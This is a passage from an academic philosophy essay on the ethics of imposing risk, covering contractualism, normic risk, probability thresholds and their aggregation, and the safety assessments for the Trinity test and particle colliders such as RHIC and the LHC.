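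The ex ante view has more trouble when people's interests conflict from the start. In Frick's mining case, a company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped underground, or spend the money on reducing the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 future miners. On the ex ante view, Jones has by far the strongest complaint because he faces certain death, so the company should rescue him, even though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 future miners it would save 20, and Frick concedes that his theory then goes too far. He would count the greater loss of life as a separate reason for the safety work. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, likewise finds that ex ante contractualism fits many public-health cases but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

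### Jeb and the falling debris

The ex post view has the opposite fault of forbidding too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million such people, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so we can expect about ten injuries. Losing an arm is worse than giving up flying, so if nobody compensates the victims, the ex post view prohibits air travel. The ex ante view permits it, because never flying is worse for a passenger than so small a risk is for Jeb.

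Endörfer argues that compensation changes how the ex ante and ex post views compare. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. If every victim receives that much, nobody has a complaint strong enough to ground the planes, so even the ex post view permits flying. But ex ante contractualism cannot explain why Jeb should get the $500,000. Paying each of the ten million people 50 cents has the same expected value for each of them as compensating the victims, and the same expected cost of $5 million. If the airlines offered everyone a dollar instead, a risk-neutral person would prefer that to the promise of $500,000 if injured. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the dollar was his compensation.

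This is a good argument for paying victims, but it can't justify leniency about deaths under the ex post view, because no payment can make up for a death. Defenders of the ex post view need another reason to permit flights that will eventually kill someone on the ground.

Some contractualists have sought a position between the two. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends discounting complaints by objective risk rather than by risk given what we know. This would presumably protect the hostage in the weak box, whose position is already settled, but Rüger doubts that objective chances of the required kind exist. Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, is more pessimistic. She argues that contractualist principles either add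 up harms after all or would rule out nearly everything people do.

### Where the lines reappear

None of these views needs a single probability threshold for every act. If m is 10 and death is as bad as losing $10 million, toast worth 50 cents can justify a risk of death of up to one in 200 million, and something worth $50 can justify a risk a hundred times greater. Each act still has a limit, but it depends on the act's benefit. On the High Risk Thesis, a tiny increase in probability can turn an act that infringes no right into one that only weighty reasons could justify, whereas on McCarthy's view it only means that the act must do slightly more good.

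Other lines are harder to remove. Charles Fried has to say which risks are normal. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, holds that people may impose some risks because a general ban would restrict their freedom too much, but need sufficient reasons to impose others, so he has to separate the two groups. Ex post contractualists need a point at which a harm becomes foreseeable, or the remotest chance of a death would give someone a full complaint. Endörfer puts it roughly where each of n people faces a one-in-n risk, and describes this as near-certainty that somebody will suffer the harm. But if the risks are independent, the chance is only about 63 percent, as it was for the polluted river. Wherever the point lies, exposing more people to the same risk can make a policy impermissible. A one-in-ten-million risk to each of 100,000 people will probably harm nobody, but the same risk to each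 of 50 million people has a 99 percent chance of harming someone.

If McCarthy means what he says about radiation, his view has a threshold too. If a little good can justify a tiny risk, but no amount can normally justify that much radiation, then there must be a probability of death above which no amount of good is enough. That probability is a wrongness threshold, and we cannot find it by weighing alone. He could avoid the threshold by saying that enough good would justify any risk, but then a large enough benefit to other people would justify killing someone for certain.

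## Drawing the line by normality, knowledge or common practice

Playing Russian roulette with a revolver picked at random from a pile is no more dangerous than making toast if enough of the revolvers are empty. A fixed probability threshold can't distinguish the two, and neither can McCarthy's weighing, since the burden on the person at risk is the same. Some philosophers therefore look for a difference other than the probability of harm.

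### What the agent intends

Thomson suggested, and McCarthy agreed, that playing roulette and making toast differ in intention. On McCarthy's view both acts infringe a right, but the roulette player does so intentionally because imposing a risk of death is the point of the game, whereas the man making toast only foresees a risk. This account doesn't cover Smith's example of a man who plays low-risk roulette only to get a slice of toast, since he has no wish to endanger anybody.

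McCarthy could say that this man intends the risk as a means to the toast. Smith replies that the man with the toaster would then intend his risk too, because both men want only toast and get it by a method they know will endanger somebody.

However, if the sponsor pays only for a genuine game, the player needs the risk, because a gun he knew to be empty would earn him nothing, whereas a perfectly safe toaster would make toast just as well. The example is easy to repair. If the sponsor only wants a video of someone pulling a trigger, and the player takes a revolver from the pile because it is the nearest one, he no longer needs the risk, and the sleeper could still use force to stop him.

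### What nearly everyone does

Nozick looked instead at the role an activity plays in people's lives. Almost everyone drives or depends on people who do, so a ban on driving would seriously disadvantage them. Hardly anyone plays Russian roulette on strangers, and those who want to would lose nothing important if it were banned. Fried's pool of "normal" risks relies on a similar idea.

Whether an activity is common depends on how we describe it, which worried Nozick. Few people play roulette on sleepers, but it can also be described as playing a game, which nearly everyone does and which matters to them. Driving a vintage tractor to church is rare too, but that doesn't make it wrong.

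Smith gives counterexamples to the common-practice test in both directions. If hardly anybody owned a toaster, making toast would not become as bad as playing roulette. And in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, a village draws lots every year and stones the loser to death. The villagers think the custom is important, but their belief does little or nothing to excuse it. The test would also have counted against the first motorists, since almost nobody else drove. Common practice may matter indirectly, because people who share an activity often share its benefits, but then the sharing of benefits is what justifies the risk.

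### How much explaining a death would need

Smith's own answer begins with how we would react if somebody died. If the roulette player shot the sleeper, nobody would wonder how that could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and could just as well have been in that one. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, we would want to know what started the fire, what it spread to, and why nobody put it out.

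Smith calls an outcome abnormal if it would need special explanation. A rare outcome need not be abnormal in this sense. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is extremely rare, but no set needs more explanation than another. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach 2020), which introduced this way of measuring risk, contrasts the lottery with a car that won't start. Someone who says "that's not normal" about the car means there must be a reason, such as a dead battery. *Reverse-Engineering Risk* (O'Sullivan and Mace 2024) adds that what needs explaining depends on the evidence, not on whether anybody is curious.

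To measure abnormality, Smith ranks possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could go. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. An event's abnormality, ab, is the rank of the most normal worlds in which it happens. The abnormality of a harm H, given an act A, is

ab(H given A) = ab(H and A) − ab(A)

The act infringes a person's right if this number, for harm to her, is below a threshold t. A low number means a high "normic" risk.

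Suppose a fatal toaster fire needs three separate mishaps, and each adds one rank of abnormality. The neighbour's death then has an abnormality of 3. If t is 2, making toast infringes no right.

For roulette, the abnormality is 0 however many revolvers there are. The bullet must be in some chamber, so at least one of its possible positions has rank 0. All the positions are equally normal, so they all have rank 0, including the one that kills the sleeper. Smith accepts that adding revolvers lowers the risk in the probabilistic sense and may make the game less bad, but in his view it never makes the game equivalent to making toast.

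He also tentatively suggests why abnormality might matter to rights. If making toast leads to a fatal fire, the man who made the toast is only partly responsible, because faulty wiring or a gas leak also contributed. If the roulette player kills someone, he is fully responsible, because no outside factor intervened.

It is less clear whether people ordinarily think of risk this way. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagined two bombs with the same tiny probability of exploding. The first explodes if six particular numbers come up in a lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously says a sentence in Polish in her next speech. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is clearly riskier, and it is also riskier on the normic account. Ebert and colleagues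 surveyed 105 people, who tended to prefer the second bomb, but most judged the two risks equal.

A more serious problem is that some everyday risks also work like lotteries. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, note that a given uranium atom is very unlikely to decay in the next year, but that its decay would be normal. Granite contains traces of uranium. If a decay in someone's granite worktop gave a dinner guest cancer, nothing need have gone wrong with the worktop, so inviting the guest seems to infringe her right just as roulette would. Smith could reply that cells normally repair such damage, and that a failure to repair it needs explaining. But if repair sometimes fails at random too, this reply doesn't work, and the problem of paralysis returns for risks of this kind.

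### From a group to one of its members

Normic risk gives a different answer to McCarthy's polluter. Somebody in a group can come to harm only if a particular member does. The most normal world in which anyone comes to harm is therefore also the most normal world in which some particular person does, so

ab(someone is harmed) = the lowest of the members' own abnormalities

If three neighbours' abnormalities are 4, 2 and 7, the group's is 2. With t set at 3, the act poses a high risk to the group and infringes the second neighbour's right. A high normic risk to a group always means a high normic risk to at least one member, and to all of them if they are equally exposed. If risk is measured by probability instead, the risk to the group can be high while the risk to each member is tiny, as in the river example.

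The usual description of the polluter leaves open how abnormal the harm would be. Smith supposes that each person's dose varies within a range and that only the highest doses do harm. A harmful dose would then be bad luck and need no special explanation. Using the pond infringes one person's right and using the river infringes a million people's, so using the river is worse, as most people think.

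### Small risks that never add up

The same formula prevents low normic risks from adding up to a high one. Ebert and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people often reason as if small risks don't add up. For example, a driver who has checked the petrol, the oil and the tyres concludes that the car is unlikely to break down. Courts convict someone of theft if the prosecution proves each part of the charge beyond reasonable doubt: that he took the property, that he meant to keep it, and that the owner had not agreed. If a court is 95 percent sure of each part and the parts are independent, the chance that all three are true is only about 86 percent. Ebert and colleagues concede that such practices may need reform.

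In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith (2022) gives an example that counts against his own account. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so any failure would need explaining. If each support has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 percent chance of collapsing. But the roof's normic risk of collapsing is low, because it is no higher than the highest normic risk of failure among the supports. Surely nobody should move in without considering the risk of collapse.

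Smith left that problem open, but he has since pointed out that people could have two rights, one against high normic risk and one against high probability. A landlord who let tenants move in would then infringe their rights because of the 18 percent probability. This is a sensible revision, although it brings back the problem of choosing a probability threshold.

Hirvelä and Paterson think it is obvious that risks add up. Someone who loses a bet if a die lands on 5 or 6 is at greater risk than someone who loses only on a 6, but their normic risk is the same. Smith replies that, unlike probabilities, explanations don't add up, since a 5 or a 6 needs no less explanation than a 6.

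They also objected that any outcome of rank 0 counted as having the highest possible risk, so a coin landing heads was as risky as it landing either heads or tails. Smith (2026) replied in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* by extending the scale upwards, so that a harm is riskier still if its absence would need explaining. Roulette with a bullet in every chamber now has a higher normic risk than roulette with one bullet, because only something like a misfire could save the sleeper. But one bullet and five bullets still have the same normic risk, in the middle of the scale.

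Smith says that a middle risk of something as bad as a death is already very high. A middle risk of a bruise would not usually be called very high, so the threshold seems to depend on the size of the harm, much as Nozick's did.

### Ignoring abnormal outcomes

Smith also uses these ranks in his de minimis rule, which lets an agent ignore outcomes that are too abnormal rather than too improbable. The rule addresses Barrington's case of Doris, a commander who ignored a missile malfunction by dividing it into two outcomes. At least one of the two must be as normal as the malfunction, so if she has to consider the malfunction, she has to consider that outcome too.

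Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections to this rule. It, too, treats their two playground paints as equally good if the condition that makes one of them dangerous is abnormal enough. It may also let doctors ignore abnormal diseases that are cheap to treat, such as Addison's disease, a hormone disorder that can be fatal. Finally, it might ignore the worst cases of a hazard, because these may be the most abnormal. High levels of radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release, are more dangerous than ordinary levels but also more abnormal.

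Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers the paint example by letting an agent break ties using expected value calculated over every outcome. This favours the safe paint, and it would also settle Barrington's choice between two brain implants. But it only works for exact ties. If the dangerous paint costs a cent less, it has the higher expected value on the outcomes the rule counts, so the rule lets the agent buy it.

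Smith answers the medical objection by saying that abnormality depends on the evidence. If a woman has no symptoms and knows of no tick bite, her having Lyme disease may need a lot of explaining, and she can reasonably ignore the possibility when booking a holiday. It needs less explaining if she finds a bite. Once she has a rash and a fever, those symptoms would need another explanation if she did not have the disease.

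Radon is a similar case. If we know only that building materials usually release little of it, a high level in one wall needs no special explanation, but it would need one if inspectors had tested that wall and found nothing.

Smith accepts that some terrible outcomes are abnormal enough to ignore. For example, a driver going to buy groceries might hit the car of a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. If she considered this possibility when choosing a shop, it could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive, and she might choose a worse shop because the road there passes fewer embassies.

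This is a good reason to ignore far-fetched disasters, but many disasters that engineers plan for would also need special explanation. A modern airliner normally crashes only if several things go wrong, and investigators then spend months finding out what happened. Airlines shouldn't ignore crashes just because they need such explanation. Smith's rule doesn't require this, since he also permits agents to count every outcome, but it needs a threshold that excludes the diplomat and includes the airliner.

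### A fence and a million filters

An act can be likely to harm someone even though any harm would be abnormal. Smith imagines a high fence along the polluter's river and penalties for trespassing. Anyone harmed would have had to climb the fence, which would need explaining. He sets the numbers so that there is still about a 63 percent chance that somebody gets in and is harmed. If such harm is abnormal enough, using the river infringes nobody's right, and the polluter should prefer it to the pond, where the chance of harm is only 0.1 percent.

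Smith accepts this result. He points out that a trespasser would be partly responsible for the harm, and that a stricter threshold would make more everyday activities infringe rights. He thinks people who believe the river is always worse should find a reason that doesn't depend on a right against risk.

His defence is weaker if the victims do nothing unusual. Suppose the river supplies a million homes, each with a filter that removes the chemical. Each filter has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing and poisoning one person. A failure would need an explanation, such as a cracked seal, but the victim would only have drunk a glass of water. The polluter knew that some filter would probably fail, so it is hard to see why the cracked seal should reduce his responsibility much. Adding a right against high probabilities of harm doesn't help, because each person's risk is only one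 in a million.

### New technologies

It is much harder to say what would be normal for a technology that nobody has used before than for something familiar like making toast. Suppose a company wants to release an engineered bacterium that eats spilled oil. One biologist says that it can't survive away from oil, so if it spread and poisoned swimmers, that would need an explanation. Another says that nobody knows how it will behave in the sea, and that neither outcome would be surprising.

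Someone who measures risk by probability can give each biologist's view some weight, but such compromise is harder with normic risk. Suppose the evidence allows 1,000 hypotheses about the bacterium, none more surprising than the others, and the bacterium is dangerous on only one of them. The harm then has an abnormality of 0, just as it does with one loaded revolver among 1,000. If the biologists instead regard the dangerous hypothesis as bizarre, the harm may be abnormal enough to make the release permissible. Whether the release is permissible therefore depends on how they classify that one hypothesis, and they have no experience of the bacterium.

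Smith's answer about radon suggests a testing requirement for new technologies. Before anyone tests the wall, a high level of radon needs no special explanation, but after a clean test it does. Likewise, a company would have to test its bacterium until a disaster would be surprising. This requirement is attractive and resembles what we ask of drug companies. But a new technology may have dangers that nobody thought to test for, and the tests wouldn't make those surprising. If we count such dangers as normal until there is evidence against them, almost any first use infringes the rights of everyone exposed who hasn't consented. If we instead count them as abnormal merely because nobody can describe how they would happen, a technology can become permissible because we know too little about it.

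### Knowing that nobody will get hurt

Huemer's absolutist could also avoid choosing a probability threshold t by asking what the agent knows. Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, suggested that an act is permissible if the agent knows that it will not breach a constraint. On this view, an agent may make a cup of tea if she knows that doing so breaks no promise, even if there is a remote chance that she promised not to and forgot.

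Knowledge also seems to distinguish the roulette player from the man with the toaster. As Hirvelä and Paterson note, many philosophers think that you can't know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose. If so, the roulette player can't know from the number of revolvers that his won't fire. But the man with the toaster knows, in the ordinary sense of the word, that he isn't about to kill his neighbour.

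If knowledge required certainty, nobody would know that any act was harmless, and the problem of paralysis would return. So knowledge must allow some chance of error, but these chances can add up. If a taxi company runs 100 million ten-mile trips in a year, the chance that at least one kills a bystander is roughly 90 percent at the US average rate. Suppose the company is lucky and none does. If its manager knew beforehand of each trip that it would kill no bystander, she could apparently combine these facts and know that none of the 100 million would, which is absurd. Either she lacks knowledge about some of the trips, although they are all alike, or she can't combine what she knows. In the second case, each trip may be permissible on this view while the whole year of trips is not.

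If knowing something requires more evidence when more is at stake, as Tenenbaum suggested in the case of Laura and the llama, then the knowledge view's limit on permissible risk also varies with the stakes.

A further difficulty is that knowledge depends partly on luck, because nobody can know something false. Suppose two equally careful drivers set out with the same evidence, and one of them kills a cyclist when her brakes suddenly fail. She did not know that she would kill nobody, though the other driver may have known this about her own trip. If driving is permissible only with such knowledge, the first driver acted wrongly just because her brakes failed. If knowledge is only one way for an act to be permissible, something else must make her drive permissible, and the obvious candidates are that a death was very improbable or very abnormal.

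## What the probability is measured over, and who estimates it

A risk limit of one in a million is incomplete without a unit such as "per trip", "per year" or "per lifetime". Regulators usually specify the unit. The Dutch limit for new homes near dangerous sites and the FDA's cutoff for drug residues are both one in a million, but the Dutch figure is an annual risk of death and the FDA's is a lifetime risk of cancer. Someone who lived at the Dutch limit for 80 years would run a total risk of about one in 12,500. Philosophers often leave the unit out, although many of their verdicts depend on it.

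### One trip or a lifetime of driving

Suppose nobody may run more than a one-in-a-million risk of killing a bystander. The table applies this limit to someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years at the US average rate, and then to all US drivers together.

| Unit | Chance of killing a bystander | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-mile trip | 1 in 44 million | 44 times lower |
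| One year of driving | 1 in 44,000 | 23 times higher |
| 50 years of driving | 1 in 890 | 1,100 times higher |
| All US driving in a year | Practically certain | 1 million times higher |

If the limit applies to single trips, people can take a large total risk by dividing it into small enough steps. If it applies to a lifetime, it has to be looser, because this driver would reach a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone in about 16 days. With a lifetime limit of one in 1,000, she would have to stop driving after 44 years, although her next trip would be no more dangerous than her first. She might reply that her past trips no longer count, since she knows that they killed nobody. But then her total would return to zero each day, and the limit would restrict only the driving she plans to do in the future.

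Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, quotes an example from the philosopher James Lenman that also leaves out the unit. McTweedle enjoys a country drive that imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on the locals. Lenman enjoys setting off small explosions in his kitchen, which imposes a one-in-ten risk on his neighbours. Lenman thinks the drive is permissible and the explosions are not, largely because the probabilities are so different. McTweedle would need about 105,000 drives, or one every Sunday for 2,000 years, to reach a one-in-ten risk, but 2,000 drivers like him would together reach it in a year. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns that risk would build up in the same way if a limit applied separately to each new AI model.

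On McCarthy's view, the unit over which risk is measured hardly matters, because benefits and expected harms grow together. If each trip is worth ten times the burden it imposes, so is a lifetime of trips. A threshold set without regard to benefits gets stricter as the unit gets larger.

### Two skiers

The choice of unit can also make a threshold give conflicting verdicts. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006; not the Smith who wrote about the revolvers), contains the best-known example. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. Your moral theory requires you to kill culpable aggressors in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone innocent. You don't know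 whether the skiers realise what they are doing.

Suppose you may shoot a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 5 percent. For each skier it is 4 percent, and the two chances are independent. You may therefore shoot either skier, whatever you do about the other one. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784

or 7.84 percent, which is above the threshold. Each shot is permissible, but firing both is not, which breaks the agglomeration principle.

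Huemer calls the principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" and describes the reverse problem. A donor believes that producing an artistic masterpiece matters more than any amount of poverty relief, if the chance of success is above some threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has a chance just below the threshold. Either gift alone would be a mistake, and the donor should give the money to the poor instead. But the chance that the two gifts together produce a masterpiece is above the threshold, so she should make both.

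He also applies the problem to criminal courts. Suppose a court may convict someone if it is 99 percent certain of his guilt. If it convicts 1,000 people at exactly that level, on average ten will be innocent, and the chance that none are is about one in 23,000. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent can accept each verdict on its own, but it seems he cannot accept the court's practice as a whole.

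### Counting by person or by choice

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that the threshold applies to each skier separately. Each skier can demand that you be at least 95 percent sure of his guilt before you shoot him, and you are. Neither can complain about the risk that the other is innocent. They conclude that you may shoot both, because neither skier individually bears the 7.84 percent risk that at least one of them is innocent.

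This is a good answer to the skiers, but it works only if the risks fall on different people. Suppose McTweedle takes his drive every Sunday for 50 years and all the danger falls on one villager. Her risk of dying is about one in 385, and she can complain about all of it. Someone who counts by person must still decide whether to add up her risk over a day, a year or a lifetime. Counting by person also doesn't help with the polluted river, where each person's risk is tiny but somebody will probably be harmed.

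In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney instead measures the probability separately for each choice. Most deontologists think you may not tell a lie now even if it is the only way to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. Tarsney takes this to show that deontologists judge each choice by itself, without trading it off against the agent's other choices. On this view, a pair of choices has no combined risk to compare with the threshold, so if you may make each choice, you may make both.

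Jackson and Smith anticipated something like this and imagined killing both skiers with one bullet, which looks like a single act with a 7.84 percent risk. Tarsney answers that you still make two choices, and compares the case to a machine with four buttons. One button sends a friend a white lie about his haircut, one steals $1,000 from a corporation for charity, one does both, and one does neither. Although you press only one button, you decide about the lie and the theft separately.

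But if you can only shoot both skiers or neither, Tarsney agrees that you face one choice, and the threshold forbids shooting. His view therefore implies that you may kill both with one bullet only if you could also have shot them separately, which he admits is extremely counterintuitive. Aboodi and colleagues avoid this result because each skier's chance of innocence is 4 percent however many bullets you use.

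In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach shows that the problem also arises outside the skiing case. He imagines a society that can improve its future happiness by running a small risk, every week, that a child will live in torture. If the threshold is 5 percent and the weekly risk is 0.1 percent, the cumulative risk passes the threshold in the 52nd week. Lee-Stronach proves that a theory must treat some morally equivalent acts differently if it allows some risks of breaking a constraint, absolutely forbids others, and judges each act only by its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. Such a theory would permit the weekly risks described one at a time but forbid the same risks described as a year-long programme.

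He considers two ways such theories could avoid the problem. They could give priority to one level of description, or accept that a series of acts has moral properties that the separate acts lack. The proof also doesn't apply to theories that compare an act with its alternatives, such as one that forbids any act that doesn't minimise wrongdoing.

Judging risks at one level of description rather than another is reasonable if people decide at that level. Someone who takes a job 20 miles from home decides to make thousands of trips, so it makes sense to judge the commute as a whole. The society could likewise decide on the year-long programme in advance. But people often take a series of risks one at a time without deciding on the series, and competing companies can together create a large risk that none of them chose.

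### Which drivers to compare her with

Even for a single trip, the average US rate may be the wrong one. A driver belongs to many groups with different accident rates. Suppose drivers her age kill one bystander per 900 million miles, drivers in her city one per 200 million, and drivers of her kind of car one per 400 million. Her ten-mile trip then has a one-in-90-million, one-in-20-million or one-in-40-million chance of killing a bystander, depending on the group. A group that combines all three features would fit her better, but it may be too small to have a reliable rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

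Burri assumes that the right group is the one that shares every feature an expert would consider relevant, but she argues that we usually can't put numbers on all those features. In her main example, you want to know how much risk you impose by walking your pit bull, Faustus. You work out from national statistics that dog walks cause 1.37 accidents per million hours. Faustus belongs to a dangerous breed and you live in a crowded city, but he is good-natured and on a leash, and you have a lot of experience with dogs.

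You could look for a study of each factor, but this would take a long time, and many of the studies don't exist. You could also guess. Burri's dog owner multiplies the national figure by ten for the breed and by two for the city, then divides it by five for experience, by two for temperament and by two again for the leash. These guesses happen to cancel out, so the result is the national figure. But if the breed actually raises the risk a thousandfold, the result is a hundred times too low. Or you could use the national figure unchanged, knowing that it leaves out most of what distinguishes your walk from other people's.

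Burri concludes that a conscientious expert would often decline to put a number on the probability. If the permissibility of walking your dog Faustus depends on that number, it will often be indeterminate, which she finds implausible for something so ordinary. She would still use statistics to set rules for society, such as leash laws that keep the total number of accidents low without restricting owners more than necessary. Individuals should normally follow these rules and depart from them only for reasons connected to the rules' purpose. For example, a retired police dog handler may skip a compulsory training course, and a beginner should not adopt an aggressive dog that could overpower him, even if he always keeps it on a leash.

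Her objection matters less when a risk is far from the threshold, as she allows. An unusually safe dog owner can treat the national average as an upper bound. A driver would have to be 44 times as dangerous as the average before a ten-mile trip passed a limit of one in a million, and drivers can usually rule that out without knowing their exact risk. The difficulty is greater for a new technology, because there are no accident statistics to base the rules on.

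### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists on the Manhattan Project had no such statistics when they considered whether a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues calculated that it would not, because the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it. According to Häggström, they ended their report by saying that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and satisfactory experiments were lacking. He is troubled that the Trinity test of July 1945 went ahead despite such doubts. But he dates the report to 1946, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what the physicists believed before the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that they already knew by the time of the test that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

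Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, reportedly set a threshold. According to the account of his 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he had decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

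The physicist Adrian Kent doubts that either number came from a calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he points out that Konopinski's report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's article, and Kent infers that Compton did regard three in a million as roughly the highest risk he could accept. A three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

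### The survival of the Moon

Kent mainly criticizes the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. In 1999, some people worried that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. They had theoretical reasons to think such particles could not arise, but they also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. One group relied on the survival of the Moon and the other on the observed rate of exploding stars.

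The group that used exploding stars concluded that the chance of catastrophe was below one in 50 million over RHIC's ten-year life, and that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent points out that the second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. One in 50 million over ten years is one in 500 million a year. If the true risk were that high, running the collider for 500 million years would have about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth.

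The group that used the Moon gave several limits on the risk, and in its first paper it described one of them, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew such remarks, recalculated its limits, and declined to decide what risk was acceptable. Its most cautious new limit was one in 100,000. With six billion people then alive, that is 60,000 expected deaths, and even the limit of one in 50 million is 120. Kent doubts that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

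Kent stresses that these are upper limits, not estimates, and that the real risk may well have been zero. The Moon's survival rules out only risks high enough to have made that survival unlikely. At the group's stated limits, the Moon would have had about a 37 percent chance of lasting until now. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) had also noted that the limits would fail altogether if strangelets had certain unfavourable properties.

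To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from a British rule for nuclear waste, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to a small group of people until it was below one in a million a year. Lowering that limit in proportion as the death toll rises from about five to six billion gives roughly one in 10¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations makes it one in 10²². The 10¹⁵ limit is about a hundred times stricter than the dam safety rule extended to everyone alive. Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity, around one in a billion a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year against their will could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

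### When the safety argument is wrong

No physicist can honestly promise a risk of one in 10¹⁵ on the basis of a single calculation, because the calculation might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability we need is

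P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

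One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, despite having strong reasons to be careful. The argument about RHIC and exploding stars had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance that at least one step is wrong.

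A risk estimate can be wrong even when its arithmetic is right, because the model may be flawed or the underlying science incomplete. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the reactions of one kind of lithium. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The safety case for the RHIC particle collider was also flawed. If collisions often destroyed planets, only people on surviving planets would be around to look for evidence, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, five years after the collider started running, and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year.

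The formula raises the estimate only because the reported risk is so low. If a report gives a 10 percent risk, allowing for a possible flaw hardly changes the estimate. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

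The hardest number to justify is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If it is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe is only two in a billion. If it is one in ten, the total is one in 10,000. A mistake in a proof that a collider is safe doesn't make the collider dangerous, and most experiments have no known way of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues agree that we have very little idea what this number should be for the Large Hadron Collider, the larger accelerator at CERN near Geneva, but they think anyone who wants to assume a very low one should argue for it. That seems fair when there is a specific mechanism to worry about, but the result then depends almost entirely on a guess.

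This makes it hard to show that a risk falls below a very low threshold. The dam safety rule, extended to everyone alive, allows a one-in-8-trillion chance of catastrophe a year. If the safety argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below one in 8 billion. Claiming an even smaller probability doesn't help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the LHC, spoke of probabilities below one in 10⁴⁰, but the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than that.

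Additional arguments can help, provided they don't share the same weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million. Mangano's study took a similar approach, arguing that any tiny black holes from the LHC would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any fast-growing neutral ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But Kent warns that theoretical and observational arguments often rest on some of the same physics, so they may fail together.

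### Whose estimate counts

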